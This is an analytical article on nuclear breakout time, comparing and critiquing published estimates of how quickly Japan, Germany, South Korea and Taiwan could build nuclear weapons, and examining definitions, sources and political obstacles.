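# Nuclear breakout time: how long a state with an advanced civil nuclear sector would need to build a weapon

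## What breakout time means

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a stated nuclear goal after deciding to pursue it. The goal might be a first bomb, something well short of one, or something far beyond it. Analysts mostly apply the idea to countries that have no nuclear weapons but have an advanced civil nuclear sector, meaning power reactors, fuel plants, research institutes and trained staff, all under commitments to peaceful use. Japan, South Korea and Germany are the usual examples, though the case of Iran made the phrase familiar.

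Published estimates of breakout time for a single country can differ by almost two decades. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, told a Polish newspaper in 2025 that Germany could make nuclear weapons in a few months, though he called this a theoretical assumption (Song Minh, *Shocking statement about Germany's ability to make nuclear weapons*). *Germany and nuclear deterrence* (2026), by the Warsaw research institute OSW, says Germany could do so "within a few years" if it had the political will, a great deal of money and a favourable international climate. Michael Rühle, who spent 32 years on NATO's international staff, writes in *Germany's (Reluctant) Nuclear Arsonists* (2026) that a true nuclear option would take 20 years or more.

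Some of this gap comes from disagreement about Germany. Grossi says it has the material, technology and know-how, while Rühle thinks the exit from nuclear power has left it with very little to build on. But much of the gap comes from the two men estimating different things. Grossi was talking about the time needed to build a weapon, while Rühle's 20 years also cover command systems, satellites and the missiles or submarines that would carry the weapons.

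Estimates for Japan also vary, sometimes within one article. In *Trump shock spurs Japan to think about the unthinkable* (2025), a Reuters story on the website of the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, a senior lawmaker says that Japan could build a nuclear weapon in as little as six months, while analyst Jennifer Kavanagh says that within a couple of years it could build one small enough to fit on a missile. Both could be right. In *Japan: Joining the Nuclear Weapons Club? It Could*, Holmes (2012) says that Japan might manage a crude device in six months to a year, but that a working arsenal would take "many years".

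### When the clock starts

A breakout estimate needs a starting point as well as a goal, but writers often leave the starting point unstated. The clock could start when a government first studies building a weapon, when it secretly orders one built, or when it openly decides to build one.

Measuring breakout time from a state's first study of a weapon gives the longest durations and the oddest results, because some states study the option and never start a programme. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) counts thirty-one countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Seventeen of them launched one and ten acquired deliverable weapons, which leaves fourteen that never began. *How Long For Japan To Build A Deterrent?* (Lewis 2006) describes official Japanese studies from 1968 and 1995, and Japan built no weapon after either.

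A secret order makes more sense as a starting point, at least for historians, who can look for the document afterwards. Foreign governments usually can't see such an order at the time, and there may not be one. Levite and Dalton (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a long Carnegie Endowment essay, that a state can come close to a weapon without making formal or explicit choices to do so, and that its aims can change midway.

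Most forecasts about Japan or Germany count from the moment the government decides to build a weapon. They leave out the time taken to reach that decision, which might be most of the total for a democracy with a sceptical public. They also tend to assume that the state then proceeds with full backing. Levite and Dalton distinguish an open breakout from a "sneak-out", in which a state goes ahead in secret. They presume that secrecy would slow the work, but say that a rigorous comparison of the two would be extremely difficult.

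Breakout time also depends on what the state already has on the day it decides to build a weapon. A six-month estimate for a state that has long been preparing is a very different claim from the same estimate for a state that has not, and readers can't tell from the figure alone which is meant.

### Four finish lines

When officials use the word "breakout" on its own, they usually mean producing enough fissile material (highly enriched uranium or plutonium) for one weapon. *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) gives this as the common definition and warns that people often confuse breakout time with the total time needed to build a bomb. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) also reserves "breakout" for material and reports a separate estimate for weaponisation, the work of turning that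 material into a usable weapon. Estimates of days or a week for Iran before the airstrikes of June 2025 covered only the material.

Officials have decent reasons for quoting the narrowest number. Levite and Dalton argue that fissile material is a critical bottleneck that outsiders can observe relatively well and quantify. The IAEA's non-proliferation work also covers this material and the activities around it, while no institution has a formal mandate to monitor warheads or missiles. The Congressional Research Service quotes a State Department official who called breakout "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals in the negotiations with Iran. The number also gives other governments a rough idea of how long they would have to intervene.

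Breakout estimates can mislead when people quote them without explaining what they measure. Levite and Dalton understand why people use breakout time, but say it can produce "very misleading assessments". The Arms Control Association adds that it measures a state's capability, not whether its government wants a bomb. Breakout time is also a better measure for Iran than for Japan, which has had reprocessing capabilities since the 1970s and where the debate is at least as much about the warhead and the missile.

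The next stage is the first device, a state's first working nuclear explosive, whether or not anybody could deliver it. For decades analysts treated a state's first nuclear test as the moment it became a nuclear weapon state. Hymans (2010), in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?*, describes how they have increasingly judged by fissile material instead, and he thinks the choice has significant consequences for policy. Outsiders can detect a test, but analysts disagree on whether an untested weapon should count as well. A test also does not prove that a state has an arsenal. India set off a nuclear device in 1974 but, by Levite and Dalton's account, probably did not begin producing a stockpile of weapons or their components until the 1980s or early 1990s.

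A third and more demanding goal is a warhead that the state can deliver. This requires miniaturisation, making the warhead small and light enough for a missile or combat aircraft, and a delivery system, the aircraft, missile or submarine that would carry it. Levite and Dalton note that a state could be three to six months from a device and still need longer for a deliverable warhead.

Lewis suggests why officials quote longer breakout times than commentators do. A commentator risks nothing by saying that Japan is six months away, but an official who has to ask for billions and defend a reversal of national policy will want a warhead and a missile that work together, and will therefore quote a longer time. Lewis also looked for the origin of the six-month figure for Japan. The oldest mention he could find was a 1986 newspaper quotation from an unnamed "local expert". A more precise version,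 183 days, had circulated in the press for years without anyone producing the original article. He compared the figure to the biblical forty, a round number that stands for a rough idea. The figure may still be right, but its sourcing is weak for a claim repeated so often.

The last possible endpoint for breakout time is a force that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, which strategists call second-strike capability. Japan and Germany both rely on extended deterrence, or a nuclear umbrella, which is the promise of a nuclear-armed ally (in their case the United States) to protect them. The argument for a national bomb is usually that this promise has become less believable. In *The Need for a Cost-Benefit Analysis for Nuclear Debate in Japan*, Michiru Nishida (2025) doubts that a first bomb would fill the gap. Japan's early force would be small and primitive, so an adversary might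 be tempted to destroy it first. To deter that, Japan would have to threaten to use its weapons early, which he finds hard to believe of the only country to have suffered atomic bombings. Credible deterrence would need several types of survivable force, on a timeline "far longer than simply manufacturing nuclear bombs". If he is right, the short estimates matter little to a country that wants a bomb because it fears its ally will abandon it.

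### Civil plants, safeguards and the treaty

Enrichment and reprocessing plants matter most when analysts judge how close a civil nuclear sector is to a weapon. Enrichment plants turn natural uranium into reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants recover plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both have civil purposes but could in principle supply fissile material for weapons, so inspectors pay them special attention.

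Reactors alone are a poor guide to breakout time. Germany shut its last three power reactors in 2023, but OSW notes that an enrichment plant at Gronau still commercially produces low-enriched uranium for nuclear power stations. A country can also have a large fleet of reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. These five undertake to pursue disarmament. Every other state that joins promises "not to manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

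The IAEA uses safeguards to check that civil nuclear material stays in peaceful use. A government declares its whole inventory of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. Inspectors visit and monitor those facilities, and the agency also has the authority to look for undeclared material and activities.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) does not define "manufacture". This matters for breakout time because, Levite and Dalton argue, a state can come very close to a weapon while complying with its obligations. They say the negotiators understood this, since many governments would only renounce nuclear weapons if they could keep some option for an extreme emergency, including a right to withdraw on ninety days' notice. The countries with the shortest breakout estimates are in this legal grey zone, most of them quite openly. The treaty is also under strain. Its 2026 review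 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document, although the Berlin institute SWP (2026), in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!*, thinks it wrong to read this as a catastrophe.

### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear latency means having much of the capability needed for a weapon without having built one. Scholars measure it differently. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count any state with a working enrichment or reprocessing capability, and find that 32 states have had one at some point. Levite and Dalton also require that the capability be an unintended by-product of peaceful or other military programmes.

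Nuclear hedging means deliberately keeping or expanding the ability to build weapons as an option for later, whereas latency can exist without such a plan. In an earlier article, Levite proposed hedging as an explanation for the nuclear behaviour of many states. From outside, the two can look identical, because the same plant can supply a utility with fuel and give a defence ministry the option of a weapon. The terms also blur in South Korea, where many politicians call for "nuclear latency" and say openly that they mean the ability to build weapons, which is closer to hedging.

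A threshold state is one that observers judge able to build a weapon fairly soon if it chose to, but sources differ on how soon. Holmes reports the conventional wisdom about Japan, in which a threshold state could break out "virtually overnight". Levite and Dalton set the limit at roughly three to six months from the decision to at least one explosive device. OSW takes the term to mean a state that could build a weapon "within a few years", and reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies calls Germany a threshold state.

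Iran is the country that officials have most prominently called a "threshold state". Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, have both used the term for it. For Japan, the term comes mainly from non-proliferation specialists. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, groups Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as countries that can make fissile material and could build a bomb quickly, but notes that few if any foreign observers think they are running weapons programmes. Japan would probably not qualify under Levite and Dalton's stricter definition, which requires an intention to reach the threshold. They think it could build weapons within months, but see little public evidence of active plans. Depending on the definition used, a list of "threshold states" can therefore include both states that governments fear and states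 that merely have the industry.

### Four views of the answer

In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan calls the question of how quickly governments could build a nuclear weapon exceedingly important and poorly understood. He blames the poor understanding on political scientists, who often ignore the technical factors that govern the pace, and on technical writers, who often ignore the politics.

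Most published estimates fall into one of four views, which reflect the split Sagan describes. Some officials and analysts hold that a state such as Japan or Germany could have a first bomb in a few months to two years, since it already has most of what it needs. Others estimate several years for the same countries because they think civil experience carries over to weapons work less well than it seems to. A group of political scientists thinks both camps are measuring the wrong thing, and that the pace depends on how well a state manages its scientists and whether its leaders stay committed. Some strategists care less about the first bomb than about a force that would deter a nuclear-armed enemy, and they give the longest estimates.

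## The view that a first bomb is months to two years away

The shortest estimates are based on what a rich industrial state already has. The states that built the first bombs had to create a nuclear industry and train its workforce as they went along. Japan and Germany have had nuclear engineers, research institutes and precision manufacturers for decades, and Japan also has plutonium. On this view, such a state lacks only the decision to build a bomb and could have one soon after deciding, because most of the slow work is already done.

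Daniel Sneider, who lectures on East Asia at Stanford, lists Japan's assets in the Korea Economic Institute's *How the War in Iran Reshapes South Korea and Japan’s Nuclear Strategy* (2026) as a large plutonium stock, the ability to enrich uranium, rocket technology from the satellite-launch programme and fighter aircraft that could carry a nuclear weapon. He also thinks Japan has hedged deliberately for decades. If so, its short breakout time is a result of policy and not a side effect of generating electricity.

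The case for Germany rests more on general industry and skill. *The underlying issue*, by the International Peace Bureau, a disarmament organisation, quotes an open-source study whose compilers found that German manufacturing "inevitably" involves technologies relevant to weaponisation. They also saw no sign that Germany was working on a weapon. The Bureau also quotes the scholar Marina Henke, who thinks a determined Germany could still produce a small arsenal. She does not estimate how many months this would take, and she limits her judgement to "the time being".

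This view's supporters include Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, and Grossi, who runs the agency that inspects the plants in question. Their figures deserve more weight than the anonymous "six months" that Lewis tried to trace. But both men were answering an interviewer's question, and neither was forecasting what a government will do.

### The estimates for Japan

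Hecker told Sneider in March 2026 that he thought Japan could assemble a weapon in six months to a year with one fissile material, but would probably need up to two years with the other. Both estimates are for a first device, not for a missile warhead or an arsenal. The range is wider than press accounts of Japan usually allow. He thought South Korea, which has no comparable stock of fissile material, would need more than two years to obtain the material alone.

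Hecker's figures assume that Japan has decided to build the weapon and that nobody stops it. He discussed the politics separately, telling Sneider that Washington would remove "a lot of the negatives" for Japan and South Korea if it did not punish its allies for going nuclear. He also expected China to be "incensed" by any Japanese programme. His six months would therefore begin after Japan had dealt with the Americans and accepted the risk from China, and he did not estimate how long that might take.

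An older official judgement is similar but gives no timescale. In January 1994 Nick Rufford of the *Sunday Times* described a secret report from the British Ministry of Defence to the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for the British government. Jeffrey Lewis reproduces part of the story on Arms Control Wonk. According to Rufford, the ministry believed that Japan had obtained every component it needed, might already have a bomb that lacked only its plutonium, and had the expertise to "go nuclear" very quickly. An unnamed expert who had seen the report told the newspaper that Japan could have learned what it needed without breaking safeguards.

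The ministry was judging Japan's ability to build a first device. It does not discuss whether a Japanese government would want one in the passages Lewis reproduces. Its suggestion that Japan might already have built most of a bomb goes well beyond anything Hecker has said. A newspaper's summary of a secret document is also hard for anyone outside government to check.

Rufford's story mattered mainly because others relied on it. Lewis collected short estimates for Japan by various experts, from "a few months to a year" down to "weeks to months, if not days", and found that only Levite, in an earlier article, had offered any evidence, which was Rufford's story. Lewis objects that Levite did not examine the story's credibility, and that the *Sunday Times*, one of the few sources behind the well-known six-month figure, never mentioned six months.

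Chinese officials and experts give the shortest estimates. Russian outlets reported two different claims from remarks that Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, made to the Russian news agency TASS in October 2026. Life.ru's *«Надо покрутить отвёртку»* (roughly "just turn the screwdriver", 2026) reports Dai saying that Japan could in theory make a bomb within a few weeks if the authorities gave the order. Мамаев (2026), in *В Китае предупредили о возможных ядерных амбициях Токио*, reports a much larger claim, that Japan could in theory make thousands of warheads in a few dozen days because it holds more than 40 tons of plutonium.

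The larger claim is not believable as an estimate of breakout time. Levite and Dalton estimate that a threshold state would need three to six months to build a single device, while Dai reportedly gives less time for thousands. He seems to have mistaken a stock of material for a stock of weapons. The material is also less available than his figure implies. Sneider puts Japan's plutonium at 45 tons, of which only eight are in Japan. Sneider calls it "weapons-grade", which is doubtful because it comes from used power-reactor fuel. The plutonium in Japan is also under safeguards, so a government that took it for weapons would be breaking its commitments in front of inspectors.

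Dai's figures rest on the political assumption that Tokyo wants the bomb. He accuses the Japanese right of seeking an arsenal and says a push to loosen nuclear restraints began when Sanae Takaichi's government took office. China's defence ministry agrees. In China Military Online's *Japan's pursuit of nuclear weapons has become a real threat* (2026), ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang calls the threat real "rather than potential" and says that Japan has stockpiled far more plutonium than its civil sector needs. He was responding to reports of a draft defence proposal from Japan's ruling party. The draft called for submarines able to carry long-range missiles, but for nuclear deterrence it sought a more credible American umbrella, the usual alternative to a national bomb.

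Beijing opposes Japanese rearmament in general, so it has a reason to make Japan seem close to a bomb. Twenty years ago, Lewis concluded that the originators of the 183-day figure "clearly seem to be in China". These are reasons to give Dai's estimate of weeks much less weight than Hecker's estimate of months. Not every short estimate for Japan is Chinese propaganda, though, since Hecker reached his own figures and the oldest "six months" estimate that Lewis found was in a British newspaper.

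### The estimates for Germany

Grossi made his remark about Germany in an interview with the Polish daily *Rzeczpospolita* in July 2025, weeks after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Insajder's *Nemčija lahko dobi jedrsko orožje že v le nekaj mesecih* (2025) reproduces an English version of his answer that circulated on X. Asked how long Germany would need, he replied, "Very little. It will probably be a matter of months." Song Minh reports that Grossi called this only theoretical because European countries remain committed to the NPT.

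Grossi's estimate was for a nuclear weapon, though he did not say whether he meant a first device or a warhead that Germany could deliver. In *Iran's nuclear activity 'raises eyebrows' at IAEA* (2024), he told DW that Iran was weeks away from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb, but that a working warhead "requires many other things". His estimate of months for Germany therefore probably covers more than producing the material.

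In the same Polish interview, Grossi said that before the strikes Iran would have needed "a matter of months, maybe longer" to build a bomb, because much work remained after enrichment, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. So he thought Germany was at least as close to a bomb as Iran had been. Yet Iran had been enriching uranium to near weapons-grade, while the German plant at Gronau makes low-enriched fuel for power stations. The comparison makes sense only if German industry and expertise matter a great deal, which Rühle denies.

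The rest of the interview shows why Grossi was willing to give such a short figure. TASS's *IAEA chief sees 'law of the jungle' global order forming* quotes him as saying that all of Western Europe could make nuclear weapons, along with many Asian and Gulf countries. He warned that if even European states broke the treaty, 20 to 30 countries would soon have the bomb, deterrence would fail and somebody would use one. He was arguing that restraint, rather than a lack of skill, keeps the number of nuclear-armed states low, and a short breakout time supports that argument. His figure leaves politics out entirely because he was defending the political commitment not to build a bomb.

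On 20 July 2026 Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), a much less neutral source, said that NATO military experts believed Germany could produce the fissile material in one to three months and a first working device within a year. The SVR specified that the year did not include a full-scale test. In the passages quoted in RIA Novosti's *СВР рассказала о немецких разработках в области ядерного оружия* (2026), it names no expert and cites no NATO document. It goes further than Grossi or Hecker on politics, suggesting that officials in the German chancellery may already have conceived a plan for a German nuclear umbrella and linking this to Germany's militarist past.

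In February 2026 the SVR accused France and the United Kingdom of considering a transfer of nuclear weapons to Ukraine, and all three governments rejected the claim (Arms Control Today, *Russia Concocts Fresh Ukrainian Bomb Claims*, 2026). In April it said that unnamed EU leaders were discussing how to produce nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, called that charge baseless and judged that Moscow wanted to divide the United States and the EU (UNN, *Kremlin spreads fakes about EU nuclear weapons to split relations with US*). The SVR has also attacked German Chancellor Friedrich Merz personally, attributing his support for Ukraine to his family's Nazi past (The Insider, *Russian spy agency disinfo campaign targets German Chancellor Merz*).

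The July statement fits this pattern. It attributes the estimate to NATO, and Sputnik's *专家：若德国获得核武器将加剧欧洲局势紧张* (2026) adds that the SVR spoke of alarm in the ministries of an unnamed "key" NATO member. A reader who believed this would conclude that Germany's allies were afraid of Germany. The statement came three days after Merz announced that German forces would join a French nuclear exercise for the first time. *German Military to Join French Nuclear Exercise for First Time* (Flatoff, 2026) describes that decision as part of France's new deterrence strategy. The SVR may have been reacting to the announcement, though the dates alone do not prove it.

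The one-year estimate is not outlandish, and it is longer than Grossi's figure, but the claim that NATO experts produced it deserves no trust. This distinction is easily lost once the number is repeated. Five days after the statement, Алешин (2026) wrote as fact in *Секреты Берлина*, on the website of Russian state television, that Berlin could develop a nuclear weapon in a year, without mentioning the SVR or NATO alongside the claim.

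Not every specialist in Moscow accepted the figure. Alexander Yermakov, a strategic weapons researcher at IMEMO, an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, agreed that Germany was a threshold state and estimated that it would need one to three months to obtain the material. The SVR gave the same range, so his may not be an independent estimate. But he doubted that Germany could build a weapon within a year, as RT's *Военный аналитик Ермаков усомнился в создании ядерного оружия Германией за год* (2026) reports. According to Sputnik, he thought that Germany would need tests to confirm that the weapon was reliable, and that the main obstacle was political will, which the present leadership probably lacked. He also recalled that West Germany had considered its own bomb in the 1950s and accepted American weapons on its soil instead.

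### What the short figures leave out

Critics mostly argue that these estimates start counting too late and stop too early, not that the arithmetic is wrong.

Estimates of months to two years are too short for a usable deterrent, which requires more than a first device. Lewis makes this point about Levite's estimate of a few months for Japan, which he says ignores delivery vehicles. A 2006 Japanese government study that took delivery seriously estimated three to five years. A state that wanted weapons able to survive an attack would need even longer. Sneider describes a "window of vulnerability" between when a state visibly moves towards a weapon and when it has one, and says this window is much longer if the goal is a survivable force at sea.

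A supporter of the short estimates can reply that they were never meant to cover all this. That is a fair defense of Hecker, who spoke only of assembling a weapon, but a weaker one of the politicians and journalists who quote six months as if a country would be safe once it had a bomb.

The estimates also differ in whether they include testing. The SVR's estimate of a year leaves out a full-scale test, and Yermakov doubted that estimate partly because he would include tests. Grossi and Hecker did not mention a test in the remarks quoted here. A government in a hurry might decide to skip testing, and an untested bomb might worry its adversaries enough. But the government's own armed forces would then have to rely on a weapon that nobody had seen work. If a test is necessary, the shortest estimates are too low.

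The estimates start too late because they leave out the hardest political argument, which has barely started in Germany. OSW notes that the German parties have ruled out a national bomb. A YouGov poll in 2025 found 49 per cent of Germans against a national weapons programme and 34 per cent for it, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). A Körber Foundation survey that November found 82 per cent against Germany having its own nuclear weapons. The gap between the two polls suggests that the wording of the question matters, or that many people have not thought much about the issue. Support is higher among the young, with 44 per cent of respondents aged 18 to 24 favouring a German weapon in another poll.

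Opinion could also change quickly. OSW thinks severe destabilisation could change the German position, and people who hold the short view can fairly point out that no government would build a bomb in calm conditions anyway. In an emergency, the public might drop its decades-long opposition within weeks. Anton Khlopkov, who directs the Center for Energy and Security in Moscow, takes roughly this position. He told Russian state television that Germany has the technological potential, that its decision depends on things nobody can predict, such as relations with France after the French presidential election, and that he would rule nothing out.

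## The view that a first bomb would take several years

Other analysts estimate that the same countries would need three years, five years or longer. They accept that these countries have the engineers and the money, but argue that a civil nuclear sector exists to generate electricity, so a government wanting a bomb would have to create much of a separate weapons industry. In their view, much of the slow work would start only once the government decided to build a bomb.

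Civil plants also have owners who might object. OSW notes that Urenco, the company that runs the German enrichment plant at Gronau, belongs to the British and Dutch governments and a holding company of German energy firms. A German government that wanted to use the plant for weapons would have to persuade or defy two allied governments, as well as deal with the inspectors.

Germany also lacks any national infrastructure for building nuclear warheads and delivery systems, Swan (2026) argues in *Die Bombe für Deutschland?*, a study for Greenpeace. It has relied for decades on American weapons and on NATO's nuclear sharing, under which German aircraft would carry American bombs in a war. A weapons programme would have to take physicists and engineers from other work, such as the energy transition. Swan expects the necessary secrecy to strain a scientific system that depends on openness.

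Greenpeace opposes nuclear weapons on principle, so it had reason to welcome a long estimate. But Germany has no warhead industry, which nobody seriously disputes. The disagreement is over how long a rich country would take to create one.

### The Japanese study of 2006

In December 2006 the conservative newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* reported on an internal Japanese government study, dated that September, of what it would take to build nuclear weapons in Japan. The estimate was three to five years and $1.7 billion to $2.5 billion, according to Lewis, who discussed the story on Arms Control Wonk with the help of readers' translations. Japan then spent over $40 billion a year on defence, so cost does not explain the length of the estimate.

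Two assumptions did more to lengthen the estimate. The study did not rely on plutonium from Japan's existing power reactors, as most short estimates for Japan do. It also accounted for the delivery system, which Lewis describes as one of the main difficulties. Its figure of three to five years is therefore for a warhead that a missile could carry, and a government that wanted only a first device would presumably need less time.

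American intelligence had reached the same range almost forty years earlier. A 1967 National Intelligence Estimate predicted that Japan would need three to five years and $500 million to $600 million to develop a warhead for a ballistic missile, which Lewis puts at roughly $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion in 2006 dollars. Japan had one commercial power reactor in 1967 and more than fifty by 2006. If experience with civil reactors carried over easily to weapons, the estimate should have fallen over those decades, but it stayed the same. This is probably the best evidence for the several-years view, although later analysts may simply have repeated a familiar range, as journalists did with the six-month figure.

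Jeffrey Thompson and Benjamin Self, writing for the Stimson Center in 2003, concluded that Japan was still "far" from a nuclear weapons capability, for much the same reasons as the 2006 study, but they gave no timetable.

The leak came at a nervous moment, since North Korea had carried out its first nuclear test that October. Lewis had mixed feelings about it. He was a little worried that the 2006 study seemed to cover only how to build the weapon, not the strategic costs. Earlier official studies had asked whether a Japanese bomb would be a good idea. In 1968 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato had academics weigh the costs and benefits, and in 1995 the Japan Defense Agency took up the question because neighbouring countries feared that Japan would answer North Korea's programme with one of its own.

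The estimate reassured him. He concluded that Japan had invested heavily in civil nuclear power without gaining the expertise to assemble a device quickly, "at least, not inside six months". His claim excludes only a device within six months, so it contradicts the commentators who say six months or less but is consistent with most of Hecker's range of six months to two years for a first device.

Lewis acknowledged relying entirely on the *Sankei* article, so the evidence for the study is one newspaper's account of a leaked document. Rufford's story that Japan had a nearly finished bomb has the same weakness. A Japanese government might also want to appear far from having a bomb, although an internal paper would be an unlikely way to reassure neighbouring countries.

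### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's 26 power reactors supply about 30 per cent of its electricity, but it does not produce fissile material, largely because its nuclear agreement with the United States restricts the plants needed to make it. Kim (2024), in *South Korea’s Nuclear Latency Dilemma*, reports an expert estimate that South Korea would need at least two to three years to develop nuclear weapons, and attributes this to the lack of fissile material. By contrast, she says Japan could probably develop them within months.

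Hecker's figure for South Korea, two years or more, covers only the fissile material, while Kim's covers a finished weapon. The two don't conflict, since both are minimums. In Sneider's article for the Korea Economic Institute, Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that Seoul may be further along in the research needed for a working weapon, apparently meaning further along than Tokyo. If he is right, ranking the two countries by fissile material alone, where Japan leads, could mislead. The article gives no estimate of how much time this research might save.

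Kim also thinks South Korea's few years could shrink to a few months once it had the technology and plants to make fissile material, which fits poorly with the several-years view. It would mean that the missing plants account for nearly all the delay, and that recruiting staff, setting up institutions and checking the weapon would take very little time. She mentions this in passing, to explain why latency appeals to politicians who would like to present other countries with a finished bomb before sanctions take effect. The claim is much bolder than her estimate of two to three years and needs more support than she gives it.

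Toh and Jo (2025), in *Rethinking South Korea's Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, favour latency as a way to deter North Korea. But they say Seoul would have to invest in advanced nuclear infrastructure before it could build a weapon quickly, so even these supporters of latency do not think the present industry is enough.

The nuclear industry doesn't seem to be asking for these plants. Advocates of latency usually justify them as a source of reactor fuel or a way to deal with nuclear waste. The country does import 30 per cent of its nuclear fuel from Russia, and its waste stores are nearly full. But Kim quotes a South Korean researcher who saw "little demand" for latency among scientists, the nuclear industry or energy specialists. The pressure comes mainly from the security establishment. A government that turned to the civil sector for help with a weapons programme would be asking people who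 have shown little interest in one.

Mark Fitzpatrick compared Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in a 2016 book for the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). He calls them threshold powers because of their strong civil nuclear sectors. All three once pursued nuclear weapons and face nuclear-armed adversaries. He considers how long each would need to build a weapon after deciding to do so, but does not predict that any of them will.

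His notes include a 1978 estimate by the scholar Young-sun Ha that South Korea would need four to six years, though Fitzpatrick points out that Ha explained little of what went into it. South Korea's first commercial reactor started up that year. The country has built almost its entire civil nuclear sector since then, yet the minimum that Kim reports is still two to three years. As in Japan, decades of reactor building seem to have shortened the estimates much less than one might expect.

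Fitzpatrick also writes that governments could hope to work quietly when these countries first pursued the bomb, but that democracy and a free press now stand in the way of "building bombs in the basement". A South Korean or Taiwanese president would probably have to set up a weapons programme in public. Opponents at home and abroad would then react from the start, which matters for any timetable.

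Public debate in South Korea can make the decision to build a bomb look easier than it is. Polls consistently put support for a national bomb above 70 per cent, but in an April 2024 poll by the political scientist Victor Cha, 66 per cent of South Korean elites opposed it. Chun Yung-woo, a former national security adviser, told Fitzpatrick that most generals he met thought a national bomb would help to deter North Korea, but realised they had not thought it through when he explained the consequences. A president who acted on public support would need the cooperation of many people who oppose a bomb.

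Taiwan's civil nuclear sector, which Fitzpatrick treated as the basis of its threshold status, has shrunk since he wrote. Taiwan shut down its last working power reactor in May 2025, and a closing industry loses trained people whom a weapons programme would need. Neither Hecker nor Kim gives a figure for Taiwan, so the assumption that it would need about as long as South Korea rests on analogy.

### Germany

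OSW reports that the IISS calls Germany a threshold state. It also says Germany would need a "few years" to build a bomb, but its wording leaves unclear whether that estimate is its own or the IISS's. The estimate depends on political will, money and favourable international conditions.

The last condition is the hardest to satisfy. OSW thinks upheavals such as a collapse of transatlantic ties and the loss of the American nuclear umbrella might change German policy, but these are about the least favourable conditions Germany could face. The events most likely to make Germany want a bomb would therefore also make the "few years" estimate less reliable.

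A more precise figure, three years, spread in January 2026. *Germany Can Create Nuclear Weapons in Three Years*, published by the Latvian site BB.LV and based on a story from the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, credits the figure to the German tabloid *Bild*. *Bild* had taken it from Rainer Moormann, a chemist who has researched nuclear technology for more than three decades, and used it to comment on an interview that the former foreign minister Joschka Fischer had given to *Tagesspiegel*. Moormann said that Germany was technically capable of building an atomic bomb in three years, but BB.LV's headline left out his name and the word "technically". In the interview, Fischer argued against a national bomb. He wanted a European deterrent and said that Germany must never act alone again.

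Seven months later Moormann gave a longer estimate of about three to five years for a warhead, according to Zerkalo.az's *Германия теоретически может создать собственное ядерное оружие* (2026), an Azerbaijani summary of an article in the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. He may have become more cautious, *Bild* may have printed only the lower end of his range, or he may have been estimating the time for a bomb in one case and a warhead in the other. The Swiss article outlined scenarios for a rearmed Germany, and a national nuclear programme was only one of them.

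Moormann is best known for exposing safety problems at an experimental reactor in Jülich, so he has first-hand knowledge of German civil nuclear research, but not of weapons work. His estimate of three to five years matches the range in the Japanese study, but neither press account shows how he arrived at it. It is one informed person's judgement, so the *Bild* and *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* reports count as one source.

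Estimates are much longer when the goal is more than a bomb. Swan cites Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat member of the German parliament, who expects a credible deterrent, meaning one with second-strike capability against Russia, to take ten years. Rühle estimates that a true nuclear option would take 20 years or more.

Swan accepts that Germany could in theory pay for a nuclear force, since it has set up two special funds worth €600 billion and lifted its debt limit for defence spending. But he thinks the money would almost inevitably come out of conventional forces, leaving the army with nuclear weapons but short of everything else. Christian Mölling, who directs the think tank EDINA, rejects the idea that a bomb would be the quickest and easiest way to make Germany secure. The European Policy Centre, where he is a senior adviser, reports that he called the idea a dangerous misconception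 in a *Spiegel* article in February 2026.

### Months or years for the same country

Different goals explain part of the gap between these estimates and the short ones, but matching the goals would not remove the whole difference.

For Japan, much of the remaining gap between the estimates probably comes from one assumption about material. Kim counts Japan's 45 tons of plutonium as a reason to expect a bomb within months, but the 2006 study's plan did not use plutonium from the power reactors. Two analysts who agree about Japanese skill could therefore still differ by years. The study's plan is closer to what officials would want for a permanent arsenal, when they have good reason to be particular about material, and the short estimates are closer to what they might accept if they expected an attack.

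Analysts also disagree about which tasks to count. For Japan, Hecker spoke only of assembling a weapon. Swan, who has a survivable force in mind, counts new plants, submarines, early-warning satellites and a protected command system, as well as checking that the weapon works. He assumes that politics and international law would rule out a German nuclear test, and that Germany would have to spend billions on other ways of gaining confidence in its warheads. Yermakov, the Russian specialist who doubted the SVR's estimate of a year, thought that Germany would have to test. Both expect checking that the weapon works to be a serious task, but those who give the shortest estimates hardly mention it.

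It is harder to decide whether political delay counts towards breakout time. Swan expects mass protests, civil disobedience and constitutional lawsuits if Germany tried to build a bomb, and thinks they could practically paralyse the country. Breakout time should include delays from lawsuits that stop construction after the decision to build, but not from protests that put off the decision. Most multi-year estimates do not separate the two, so some of their extra years may come before the decision.

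This matters most for Germany, where the decision is a long way off. According to a November 2025 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, no German official had said they wanted a national bomb, and Merz firmly opposed one. The few scholars and practitioners who wanted one were on the fringes of a larger debate about American protection.

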